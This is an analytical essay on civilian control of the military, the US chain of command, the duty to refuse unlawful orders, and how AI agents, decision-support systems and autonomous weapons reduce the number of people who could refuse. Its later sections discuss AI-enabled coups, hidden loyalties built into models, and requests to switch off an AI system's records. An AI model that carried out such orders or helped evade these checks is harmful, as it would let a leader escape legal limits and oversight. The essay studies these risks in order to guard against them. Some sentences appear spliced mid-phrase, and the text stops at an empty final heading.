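# Civilian control of the military and the chain of command in the age of advanced AI

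## Civilian control, the chain of command and unlawful orders

Civilian control of the military is the direction of a country's armed forces by lawful civilian authorities. These include the executive, the legislature and the courts, and the constitution and statutes limit what each may order. This control has always depended partly on the many people a large operation needs, any of whom can object, stall or report what is going on. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of their work, from picking out targets to drafting orders, so whoever is in command may need fewer people to cooperate. Judging whether a particular use of AI stays under lawful authority requires knowing who may give an order, who may stop it, and when a soldier must refuse it.

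An army strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to seize it, and scholars disagree about what prevents that. US officers learn one answer as lieutenants, which Samuel Huntington called objective control in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). As Risa Brooks explains in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), civilians decide when and how to use force, while officers have autonomy in planning and running operations and in return stay out of politics. Brooks doubts that the two spheres can be separated so neatly. She writes that during the 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan, Gen. Stanley McChrystal and other commanders pressed for more troops while seeming to underplay the political obstacles to success. McChrystal later described himself as a "technician" who needed the troops for his operational objectives.

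Morris Janowitz, a sociologist, distrusted the separation that Huntington favored. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he argued for social integration instead, on the grounds that officers who share their society's values and keep up their ties with it will respect its institutions. Both men ultimately rely on what officers believe about their job.

Peter Feaver dropped that reliance in *Armed Servants* (2003). He treats civilians as principals and the military as their agent, much as an economist treats an employer and an employee. The agent may be "working" or "shirking", terms that the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains. In his model, officers obey when they expect civilians to catch and punish them for disobeying. Feaver also found that civilians intruded on military matters throughout the Cold War, which counts against Huntington's claim that leaving officers alone won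 it. Feaver's model is the most useful of these theories for thinking about AI, because an inspector can check for monitoring and punishment. Software has no career to lose for shirking, as an officer does, so controlling it depends more on monitoring.

### The chain of command and the bodies around it

In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions set the chain of command. It runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the commander of a combatant command, a joint headquarters that conducts operations (Central Command, for instance). That commander prescribes the chain below, through subordinate commands down to the unit. The rule begins "unless otherwise directed by the President", so the President may bypass the Secretary when giving an order. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may transmit orders and oversee the combatant commands on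 the Secretary's behalf, but he is outside the chain and has no command authority.

Forces not assigned to a combatant command fall under a separate chain of command. It runs from the President and the Secretary of Defense to the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, which recruit, train and equip forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) traces the current structure to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Congress passed the act after the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and the Beirut deployment of 1983. Some observers blamed the problems in these operations on confusion about whether the services or the joint commanders were in charge.

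A chain of command of this sort works when each order comes from someone entitled to give it, arrives unaltered, is lawful and leaves a record that others can trace afterwards. Together, these conditions make up command-chain integrity. The chain can secure some of them itself, but it depends on outsiders for the rest, and those outsiders' powers vary considerably.

Congress has the broadest powers. The Constitution reserves to it the powers to declare war, raise armies (with no appropriation for longer than two years) and make rules for governing the forces, and the Senate confirms the four-star officers who lead the combatant commands. Congress has used these powers to create commands and to withhold funding for troop withdrawals from a region. In 2026 a Senate committee reported a bill to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Feaver, in a Good Authority interview, calls the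 sharing of control between the branches an "invitation for struggle". But Congress does not issue operational orders, and the Congressional Research Service could identify no public means for Congress to track the combatant commands' spending directly.

A military judge decides whether an order was lawful, as a question of law, but usually only after someone has disobeyed it or pleaded it as a defence. Civilian courts can also hold an officer liable for obeying an unlawful order. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a manual for lawyers who counsel soldiers, cites Little v. Barreme (1804), in which the Supreme Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship on President Adams's orders because Congress had implicitly forbidden such seizures.

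Judge advocates, the military's own lawyers, take part in planning and advise commanders before orders go out. But they can only advise, and the Secretary of Defense can dismiss them, as Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Just Security's *Military Law Despite Presidential Immunity* discusses an executive order that reserves to the President and the Attorney General the authority to interpret the law for the whole executive branch, which leaves a judge advocate who reads a statute differently with little authority to insist on that reading.

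Inspectors general investigate complaints but cannot countermand an order. A service member may take a concern to an inspector general or directly to a member of Congress, and a statute prohibits reprisal for doing so.

### Obeying and refusing

Soldiers have a legal duty to obey, enforced by criminal penalties, and the Orders Project collects the relevant texts. Wilful disobedience of a superior officer's lawful command carries up to five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. Breaking a general order published by the President or the Secretary can bring two years' confinement. Enlisted members swear an oath to obey the orders of the President and of their officers, while officers swear only to support the Constitution and discharge their duties faithfully. Many officers take this to mean that they must judge for themselves whether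 an order is legal.

The law presumes that an order requiring a military duty or act is lawful, and whoever disobeys it does so at their own risk. To be lawful, an order must come from someone with authority to give it, serve a military purpose and respect the recipient's own legal rights. The recipient's conscience, religion or philosophy does not excuse disobeying a lawful order. Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, subordinates need not screen orders for questionable points of legality, and may presume that orders are lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. The practical reason is that orders send people into danger, often at short notice, and a unit could not function if each member waited for a legal opinion.

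That presumption does not apply when an order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary understanding. A soldier must refuse such an order. The Manual's example is an order to fire on the shipwrecked, who are out of the fight and are not lawful targets in any tactical circumstances. In the leading case, a court-martial convicted Lt. William Calley of murdering villagers in 1968 at My Lai, in Vietnam. His defence was that his commanding officer had told him to kill everyone there. The Court of Military Appeals rejected that defence in 1973, holding that anyone, of whatever intelligence, should have recognised such an order as illegal.

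*Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) gives the example of a drone operator whose superiors order him to fire a missile at a boat, telling him that the crew are "narcoterrorists". The order reaches him through the proper chain of command, concerns a military mission and infringes none of his own rights. Whether it is lawful depends on the reach of the President's constitutional powers, on federal murder statutes and on treaties. The operator cannot resolve these questions at his console, though a specialist may well conclude that the order is illegal, as most outside experts did when US forces carried out strikes of this kind in 2025.

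Maurer, a former judge advocate, notes that US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and no crime of failing to disobey one. The duty to refuse is enforced indirectly. A soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful order loses the defence of obedience and is liable for the killing or torture itself. The defence holds if the illegality was not manifest and the soldier did not know of it. The law therefore favours obedience most strongly when an order's legality is doubtful, because obeying is fairly safe while refusing risks a judge ruling months later that the order was lawful.

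Maurer wants Congress to write a definition, to make it an offence to issue an unlawful order knowingly or recklessly, and to treat failure to disobey one as dereliction of duty. A definition would make the clear cases clearer. It seems less likely to help the drone operator, who is as unsure of the facts as he is of the rule. Maurer also proposes that an uncertain subordinate ask a superior for clarification and that a judge advocate review the order, which would help the operator more.

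### Why an unlawful war is different

A soldier who refuses to serve because he believes the whole war is illegal has a weaker case than one who refuses an order to kill a prisoner, and US courts have been firm about this. Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army doctor, left her unit rather than serve in the Gulf War. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces held in 1995 that the duty to disobey covers only criminal acts "so manifestly beyond the legal power or discretion of the commander" that no rational doubt remains, and it upheld the trial judge's refusal to hear evidence on the legality of the deployment. Michael New refused in the 1990s to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia. The same court found the uniform order lawful and declined to rule on the legality of the deployment because it was a political question, which judges are not competent to decide. It referred him instead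 to the complaint procedures, the inspectors general and Congress.

International law reaches a similar result on different grounds. Waging aggressive war is a crime, but the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, limits the crime to people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action (crimeofaggression.info, *Definition of the crime of aggression*). The ILA American Branch (2011), the US section of the International Law Association, calls it solely a "leadership crime". A private who crosses the border under orders therefore commits no crime by taking part and has no criminal order to refuse, though he must still refuse to shoot prisoners.

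Philosophers and lawyers have worried at this arrangement for years. Rodin (2007), in *The Liability of Ordinary Soldiers for Crimes of Aggression*, called it a "liability gap" and saw at least a theoretical basis for extending liability to the ranks. Dannenbaum, in *The Crime of Aggression, Humanity, and the Soldier* (2018), comes at it from the other side. He would not punish soldiers who obey. He asks how a state can punish those who decline to kill in a criminal war, and he finds the usual justifications wanting:

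- Duress might excuse the soldier who fights. But the pressure on many soldiers falls well short of what the law normally demands for that excuse, and the threat of punishment is the very thing that needs justifying.
- Soldiers may lack the information to judge a war. Dannenbaum replies that the law elsewhere treats it as wrong to kill while unsure of the justification, and that a soldier's own leaders are interested parties with a long record of error and deceit.
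- Citizens may owe obedience to their state. The Nuremberg judges refused to let that duty override international criminal law, and soldiers may already refuse unlawful orders about how to fight, even where obeying would not have made them criminally liable.

Nohle argues in *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) that the duty to obey extends a president's power, in practice, past its legal limits, because a soldier assessing an order may consider the rules that protect human dignity but not the ban on aggression or the requirement that a legislature approve certain wars. She would give soldiers a right to refuse that courts could enforce. To the fear that armies would then dissolve, she answers that soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and that people generally err towards obedience. This is a fair reply about mass refusal, but it leaves open who decides a contested point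 of constitutional law when troops are about to deploy. At present the elected branches decide, and if they fail to, nobody lower in the chain of command has the legal standing to do so.

### Escape and misuse

Most writing on civil-military relations concerns militaries that escape civilian direction. The most extreme form is the coup, which ended over 61% of the democracies that failed between 1789 and 2008, according to Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization*. In milder forms, officers delay carrying out a policy they dislike or use the press to pressure a president.

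Civilians can also misuse a military that obeys them perfectly. An elected leader may turn it on opponents, voters or the courts, which political scientists call a self-coup when the aim is to keep or expand power. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, politically aggressive militaries were the main cause of democratic decline until the end of the Cold War, after which the typical danger became elected leaders who gradually rolled back citizens' rights. An inspector who checks only the provenance of orders will miss this kind of misuse, because the order comes from the person entitled to give it, arrives unaltered and leaves a record. The order may be illegal, but a careful leader may also find a lawful one that does the same damage.

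Habits of deference help prevent coups, but the Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* points out that they become dangerous when a president tries to draw the military into politics. More politicised militaries, in Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil, have been less reluctant to refuse. Feaver's model has the same gap, since it provides tools for monitoring the military but largely assumes that civilian leaders act in good faith. Just Security's *Obedience to Orders, Lawful Orders, and the Military's Constitutional Compact* offers a better model, in which soldiers obey and, in exchange, the chain of command, including its civilian members, maintains real procedures for keeping orders lawful. Civilian leaders break this bargain when they misuse the military.

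Commentators disagree about whether officers should ever resist lawful orders. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion that follows when a commander defies an apparently lawful order that threatens civil liberties. Graham Parsons, in Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient*, faults scholars for largely ignoring the threat from civilian leaders and thinks neutrality may sometimes require officers to resist even lawful orders. A reply in Lawfare calls that dangerous because officers' oath and training do not equip them for that role. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, would let officers refuse orders that are "illegal or manifestly unethical" if they report the refusal at once and risk the punishment. Kori Schake wants the military to stay inert and leave courts and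 legislatures to check the executive. If a lawful order corrodes democracy, she thinks the remedy is to make it unlawful.

Schake's position fits the law best, but it depends on Congress and the courts acting in time. *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (2026), a survey of service members, offers some evidence that Congress can also influence how they respond to orders. Respondents were split over how to treat anti-democratic presidential orders. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, while the same kind of message from military leaders had no effect.

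### Where AI enters the chain

All of this law assumes people at every link. AI replaces or assists them at different points, depending on its kind.

An autonomous weapon system, at the far end of the chain of command, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator once it is activated. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) cites the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that uses machine learning to recognise objects and has reportedly flown fully autonomous missions. The last person who could refuse an order is the one who activates the weapon, possibly before anyone knows what it will hit.

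Decision-support systems work further up the chain of command, proposing targets, plans or assessments for a human to approve. Israel's Gospel system combines data from drones, satellites and sensors to speed up targeting decisions, and its Lavender system looks for patterns of behaviour that may mark someone as a combatant. People still give and execute the orders, so the law on refusal applies in full, but they may not know enough to recognise an unlawful order. If the system labels a man in a house a combatant, an order to strike the house looks lawful, and a person of ordinary understanding is unlikely to spot an error in the software. Australian law has a similar test, and in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* (2023), Walker-Munro concludes that soldiers there need enough information to question the machine's output and should check it against other sources,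 such as aerial or ground surveillance, before an order goes out.

General-purpose models working as agents are harder to place in the chain of command. These models, such as the large language models behind commercial chatbots, are not built for any single task. As an agent, a model takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps and carries them out through other software, with actions such as searching records, writing code, sending messages and starting other agents. It could do the job of a logistics planner, an intelligence analyst or the staff officer who turns a commander's intent into written orders. It could also run a decision-support tool or direct autonomous weapons, so the categories can overlap in one operation. An agent can therefore operate at any link in the chain, and it can affect whether an order arrives unaltered and whether anyone can reconstruct it later. The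 military code applies to a "person subject to this chapter", and software is not a person, so an agent has no legal duty to obey or to refuse. Whether it refuses an unlawful order depends on how its developers and operators have set it up.

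## Judging whether the danger lies with the political leadership

Whoever configures a military AI agent reports up a chain of command that ends with the President. Most work on protecting advanced AI deals with foreign spies, hackers or systems that malfunction. Some writers worry instead about the lawful owner at the top of the chain. Their worry comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is so valuable to rival states that it needs state-grade security.
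2. Military and intelligence agencies can supply that security.
3. These agencies obey elected leaders, as the law requires.
4. Elected leaders may ignore constitutional, legal or ethical limits.
5. Protecting an AI system from theft therefore does not protect the public from misuse by its lawful owner.

Guards, vetting and passwords keep out people who have no right to enter, so they don't stop a president, who has that right. A system could pass every security audit and still be used illegally if its owner ordered it. This does not mean that a private company would be a better owner, or that any particular leader will break the law. The argument holds if there is a real chance that a leader will, and if the AI is powerful enough that the damage would be hard to undo.

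### The debate over a government AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known case for government control in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which he published in June 2024. The chapter is about superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work and come shortly before superintelligence. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it might not involve outright nationalisation, since AI companies could merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing does.

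Security is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. He thinks a private company probably could not protect them from the full force of Chinese espionage. He would put researchers through extreme vetting and constant monitoring and have the state guard the data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a similar conclusion from a RAND report, that preventing theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also judged most leading labs unprepared for the most capable state attackers.

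It is less certain that the agencies can supply the security the companies lack. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of some of its hacking tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. Other attackers then used one in the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and that the government could impose strict security on several companies without merging them. So the threat of theft is a good reason for government help but a weaker one for government ownership. Kannegieter (2024) thought that Aschenbrenner's claims about how soon AGI would arrive rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, but this criticism matters less for security because a model can be worth stealing well before it is an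 AGI.

Aschenbrenner also wants what he calls a "sane chain of command". He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept the power of elected government in check for hundreds of years. But he writes in a footnote that a chief executive could overthrow the government without his employees' cooperation, because AI would by then do most of their work. By the same reasoning, refusal by generals would count for much less under a president whose AI does most of the officers' work. Aschenbrenner does suggest that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, and he warns against repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb without most of Congress knowing.

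Forethought tentatively concludes the opposite, that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. With no rivals, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and someone could more easily build a hidden loyalty into the models. Checks and balances could reduce the danger, but Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. A company that competes for customers has to share access to its models or lose business, whereas a lone government project would share access only under a policy it could reverse. Forethought says it is very uncertain, which is warranted because nobody has run a project of this kind.

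People who favour a project, or at least plan for one, have proposed safeguards. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the technology unchecked. The comparison is awkward because the US President alone may order a nuclear launch, and the two-person rule binds the crews below him. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts to which Congress would give binding power over decisions such as training a new model. She also wants a protected channel for dissent and a plan for internal power grabs. The board comes closest to answering the argument, provided that the President cannot dismiss its members at will. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, to chosen officials in the executive branch and to the project's own auditors. That arrangement would help much less if the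 leadership were itself the danger than if it had missed one. *Liberty by Design* goes further by proposing that Congress and the courts have their own AI tools for oversight, on the view that new laws alone could not control an executive with superintelligence.

Some supporters of government control see it as protection against private power. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, says in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that nationalisation may become necessary if AGI threatens the constitutional order or checks and balances. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning failing AI companies into national laboratories under democratic control. The concern about private power is reasonable, since voters do not elect a company's chief executive, but the remedy relies on the government respecting the limits it is supposed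 to defend.

The United States has not created the single project that Aschenbrenner predicted. In mid-2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, companies still owned their models, and an executive order offered them a voluntary way to give the government access before release. The government had also temporarily restricted access to one Anthropic model, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide on a release. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that he wants agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The first two premises are therefore already close to official policy, even without nationalisation.

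Soldiers owe their legal duty of obedience to their superior commanders, which, as Nohle notes, makes it an imperfect tool for civilian control. It works only if the commanders respect the legal limits that the public has set on the use of force. Civilian intelligence officers are less bound to obey, because they can resign and military law does not punish them for refusing. Most people in the military and in civilian intelligence agencies nevertheless do what the leadership asks, which is normally desirable in a democracy.

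### Lawyers and inspectors general

Presidents of both parties have exceeded their powers or stretched them. Harry Truman seized steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to. George W. Bush authorised wiretaps without the warrants that a surveillance statute required. In 2011 Barack Obama continued the air campaign in Libya past the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution, arguing that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities". In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The fourth premise, which is only that leaders *may* ignore limits, is hard to deny. Events in the United States since January 2025 are a better test of whether others can hold a leader to those limits.

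In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top Army and Air Force lawyers as part of a larger purge that also removed the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Navy's top lawyer had left in late 2024, and *People Are Very Scared* (2025) reports that his acting replacement stayed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* quotes Hegseth saying he wants lawyers who "give sound constitutional advice" and do not try to be "roadblocks". More than a dozen current and former defence officials told CNN that the dismissals looked like warning shots from an administration intent on pushing the boundaries of the law.

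A president may relieve a general of a post, so the dismissals were probably lawful. Statutes forbid Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers, but it would be hard to prove that a dismissal had that purpose. There is also a reasonable case for reform. In the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), a memo of 11 March, Hegseth stresses that commanders need timely and competent advice. Under his plan, as Bloomberg Law's *Hegseth Floats Makeover of Military Lawyer Ranks* (2026) summarises it, uniformed lawyers would concentrate on operations and civilian lawyers would take on more administrative work.

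That seems inconsistent with another Pentagon decision, its plan to send judge advocates to work as temporary immigration judges and to fill vacancies in federal prosecutors' offices. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) criticises this plan. The loss of two senior lawyers should not be overstated, though. Maurer's *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* (2025) argues that institutional obstacles keep military lawyers in tactical units from stopping misuse of the forces, even when those lawyers stay in their posts.

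Trump's dismissal of inspectors general is clearer evidence of a broken rule. On 24 January 2025 he dismissed about 17 of them, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. The dismissals took effect immediately, and the emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Trump called such removals very common, and government lawyers argued that the Constitution lets a president remove executive officials without meeting those conditions. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, because he could lawfully remove them again after giving 30 days' notice.

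### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, US forces began attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. By the end of the year they had killed more than 100 people in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, and the strikes continued into 2026. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. On that view, the crews are unlawful combatants whom US forces may kill like enemies in war. Justice Department lawyers supported the strikes in a written opinion. Officials also argued that the War Powers Resolution's time limit did not apply because the boats posed little danger to US forces. Obama's lawyers made a very similar argument about Libya.

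Most outside specialists reject the claim that there is an armed conflict. They regard drug smuggling as a crime, for which the government may arrest suspects but may not kill them unless they pose an imminent threat. The Senate voted down attempts to stop the campaign in October and November 2025. Relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in one strike sued in January 2026, but no court had ruled by then on whether the strikes were legal. The president notified Congress and had a legal opinion, so the campaign is a poor example of a president ignoring all procedure. But it does show how far an executive can go on its own lawyers' reading of the law when the other branches do not act.

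The first attack raises a narrower and more troubling issue, because US forces struck again and killed two survivors whom the initial strike had left in the water. The White House said that Adm. Frank Bradley had ordered the second strike within his authority, and Hegseth denied having ordered the killing of everyone aboard. After watching the video, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, said the men were trying to right the boat and carry on, while Jim Himes, a Democratic representative, said he saw two people in distress with no means of moving. If Himes is right, the second strike closely resembles the Law of War Manual's example of firing on the shipwrecked, which the armed-conflict theory would not excuse.

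### The lawmakers' video and Senator Kelly

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence agencies, released a video telling service members that they can and must refuse illegal orders. They also said the administration was setting the military and intelligence professionals "against American citizens", according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight* reports that Trump called this seditious and wrote that the lawmakers should be "ARRESTED AND PUT ON TRIAL".

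One of the six, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, is a retired Navy captain who still draws a military pension. Hegseth censured him in January 2026 and began proceedings that could reduce his retired rank and pay. In the censure letter, Hegseth also threatened criminal prosecution if Kelly kept making such statements. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), Hegseth objected to the video and to Kelly's criticism of the boat strikes, the dismissal of senior officers and the use of troops in US cities. Prosecutors also tried and failed to get a grand jury to indict Kelly, according to a photo caption in The Pulse of NH's *Judge says Pentagon 'trampled on' Sen. Kelly's First Amendment rights* (2026).

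The government's defence has some merit. Retired regular officers remain subject to military law. The lawmakers also named no particular order, so a young soldier might have concluded that the President's orders in general were suspect. The Justice Department argued in the appeals court that Kelly's remarks taken together counselled disobedience and that judges should defer to Hegseth's finding, according to NTD's *Appeals Court Appears Likely to Reject Hegseth's Claim Against Sen. Kelly*. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that the department's lawyer also told the judges that a retired officer who does not want the obligations of military membership "must give up the benefits".

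Judge Richard Leon, a Republican appointee, rejected the government's case on 12 February 2026 and blocked the punishment while the lawsuit continued. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) that no court had ever applied the limits on serving soldiers' speech to retired ones, let alone to a retired officer in Congress who oversees the military. The government appealed later that month. At the appeals court hearing on 7 May, the judges seemed to lean towards Kelly, and Leon's order was still in force. Law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*, says Leon's opinion may persuade other courts but does not bind them.

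Kelly's case is evidence both for and against the fourth premise. A defence secretary tried to punish a senator largely for repeating a rule in the Pentagon's own manual. But a grand jury and a judge blocked the government, which appealed the judge's order instead of defying it. A serving captain would have had much weaker protection, and he may well have noticed what happened to Kelly.

### The case for deferring to elected leaders

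The strongest objections to the argument come from democratic theory and from the agencies' own history. Voters choose a president partly to change what the armed forces and intelligence agencies do, and, as Feaver puts it, civilians have a right to be wrong. An officer who thinks a policy is disastrous should say so in private and then carry it out or resign. If he stalls, he replaces the choice of voters, who cannot remove him, with his own.

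Such obstruction does happen. Gen. Douglas MacArthur publicly challenged Truman's policy in Korea until Truman dismissed him in 1951, and historians now mostly regard the dismissal as a defence of civilian control. James Jeffrey, the US envoy for Syria, said in 2020 that his team had played "shell games" to keep the leadership from learning how many US troops were there. Trump had ordered a withdrawal, and whatever the merits of that policy, he was entitled to know the number. A president obstructed in this way has a legitimate reason to replace officials, and some of what Hegseth calls roadblocks may be obstruction of this kind.

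The agencies have also abused their power without orders from a reckless president. In the 1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King Jr. and had sent him an anonymous letter that he took as urging suicide. It also found that the NSA had collected Americans' telegrams for decades. Presidents of both parties had asked for some of the intelligence on their critics, the committee found, so the leadership and the agencies sometimes shared the blame. In 2014 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) admitted that its employees had searched computers used by Senate staff who were investigating its interrogation programme. Giving such agencies more independence from the White House would reduce the danger of a president misusing them but increase the danger of the agencies abusing their own power.

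These objections defeat the broad argument that officials are naturally more trustworthy than politicians, but they are weaker against the narrower version. An election gives a president the powers of the office, within limits written by other elected representatives. Nohle observes that the Constitution places only limited trust in a president as chief executive, so it makes little sense for the military to place absolute trust in the same person as commander-in-chief. A president can override a general's advice as an exercise of civilian control, but disregarding a statute evades that control because Congress is a civilian authority too. The person receiving the order may find it hard to tell which of these the president is doing.

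### Schlesinger and Milley

In August 1974 Richard Nixon was close to resigning over the Watergate scandal, and people around him thought he was drinking heavily and in poor mental shape. By later accounts, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs that commanders should check with Schlesinger before acting on unusual White House orders. According to some accounts, this included orders to launch nuclear weapons. Nixon gave no such order before he left office on 9 August, so nobody found out whether the commanders would have checked first.

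Schlesinger could say that he was only protecting the regular chain of command, which ran through him. He was a Senate-confirmed civilian, and he feared that somebody at the White House might contact a military unit directly. But he had no authority to hold back a lawful order from the President, if that was what he intended. The law now lets a president bypass the Secretary, so the same instruction would be harder to defend today.

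Gen. Mark Milley, as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had even less authority to intervene, because the chairman is outside the chain of command. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that Milley called his Chinese counterpart on 30 October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, to assure him that the United States was stable and not about to attack. On 8 January he also met the officers who handle nuclear launch orders, reviewed the procedure with them and told them he had to be part of it.

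Milley told senators in September 2021 that he had stayed within his role. He said the defence secretary had directed his October call to China and the acting secretary's office had known about the one in January, although the acting secretary, Christopher Miller, said he had not authorised it. Milley described himself as part of the "chain of communication" and accepted that only the President could order a launch. The published accounts do not settle whether he reminded officers of a procedure that includes the chairman as an adviser, which is proper, or made his presence a condition of the launch, which would have given him a veto. Trump described the calls to China as treason. President Biden pardoned Milley in January 2025, and within days Hegseth had withdrawn Milley's security detail and ordered a review of his conduct.

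People who regard Nixon in 1974 or Trump in January 2021 as dangerous tend to find these actions reassuring, but they would be alarmed if a general did the same to a president they trusted. Both officials who intervened relied on a private judgement about the President's state of mind, and the public learned of it only afterwards. Congress could have provided similar protection openly by passing a law in advance that required a second official to confirm certain orders. Nobody would then have had to judge the President's state of mind, although a president might challenge such a law as an intrusion on his command. The improvised checks also depended on officers who would pick up a telephone and ask questions. An AI system that carries out orders by itself would remove the opportunity to ask them unless someone had designed it in.

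### Telling disputed direction from disregard of limits

Legislators and inspectors can rarely see what a leader intends, but they can often find out how the leader made a decision. A harsh or unpopular policy is not a warning sign in itself. The following things are more informative:

- Whether a written legal basis exists, and who may read it. A leader on disputed ground usually has lawyers set out a justification and lets Congress examine it. The boat strikes meet this test better than their critics sometimes allow. An opinion that nobody outside the executive may see, or one that lawyers wrote after the event, is a worse sign.
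- Whether the leader gave the notice that a statute requires. Trump could have removed the inspectors general lawfully by waiting a month and giving reasons. Skipping that step deprived Congress of the chance to object in time.
- How officials respond to losing in court. An appeal, such as Hegseth's in the Kelly case, is ordinary litigation. Continuing to do what a judge has forbidden is a direct breach, and it matters more than almost anything else on this list.
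- Who loses their job, and when. Replacing an official with a qualified successor whom the Senate confirms is normal. It is more worrying if the official had just raised a legal objection, or if the post then stays empty.
- What happens to people who object. Disciplining a soldier for disobeying a lawful order is routine, whereas punishing someone for accurately stating the duty to refuse unlawful ones discourages everyone else from asking.
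- How the order travelled. An oral order that avoids the lawyers and the usual staff as well as the Secretary of Defense needs an explanation. So does a request to give a few loyal people special access to an AI system or to switch off its records.
- Whom the order is aimed at. Action against political opponents, journalists, judges or voters needs the closest scrutiny, because those are the people who can correct or replace a leader.

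A real emergency can produce several of these signs without any wrongdoing. A president responding to an attack may give an oral order, inform Congress late and act before the lawyers have written their opinion. But the opinion, the notice to Congress and a written record of the order should follow within days. If they are still missing months later, the emergency no longer explains the delay.

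## Counting the people who could refuse an order

A leader who means to ignore the limits on his office still needs staff officers to write up his orders, lawyers to review them, pilots to move the troops, and soldiers to fire the weapons or block the doors. If he expects them to refuse, he may never give the order. As AI takes over some of these jobs, it is worth counting, both before a system goes into service and afterwards, who could stop an unlawful order. A simple headcount is misleading because some people on the list can't actually stop the order, and many copies of one AI model may all respond to it the same way.

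### Why rulers have needed cooperation

Hannah Arendt argued in *Reflections on Violence* (1969) that political power depends on numbers of people, whereas violence can rely on weapons alone, up to a point. She thought no government had ever rested only on violence, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Governments have always had far better weapons than their people, but that advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, she noted, the weapons changed hands within a few hours. Arendt allowed for one possible exception, an army of robot soldiers, which might let "one man with a pushbutton" destroy anyone he pleased.

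This dependence limits what a government can do long before anyone mutinies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand by while others did. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says that leaders trying to escape checks on their power usually can't be too brazen, because they have to give their supporters a plausible justification for each step. He also mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back amid widespread discontent, because the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation.

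### What changes when AI does the work

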